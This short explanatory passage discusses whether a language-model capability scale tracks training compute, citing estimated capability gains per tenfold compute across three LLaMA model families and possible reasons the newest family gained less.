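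Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is also measured independently of the benchmarks. If equal steps on the scale took equal multiples of compute at every level, with training methods held constant, that would be good evidence that the scale is linear in the sense of effort. Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times as much compute added about 0.41 capability units in Meta's first LLaMA family, 0.46 in LLaMA 2 and 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1.

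The smaller gain in the newest family could mean that compute had become less effective or that the scale is compressed at higher levels. With only four models in each family, it could also be chance. Larger families of models, trained by one method over a wide range of compute and tested on the same questions, would make it easier to tell which explanation is right.
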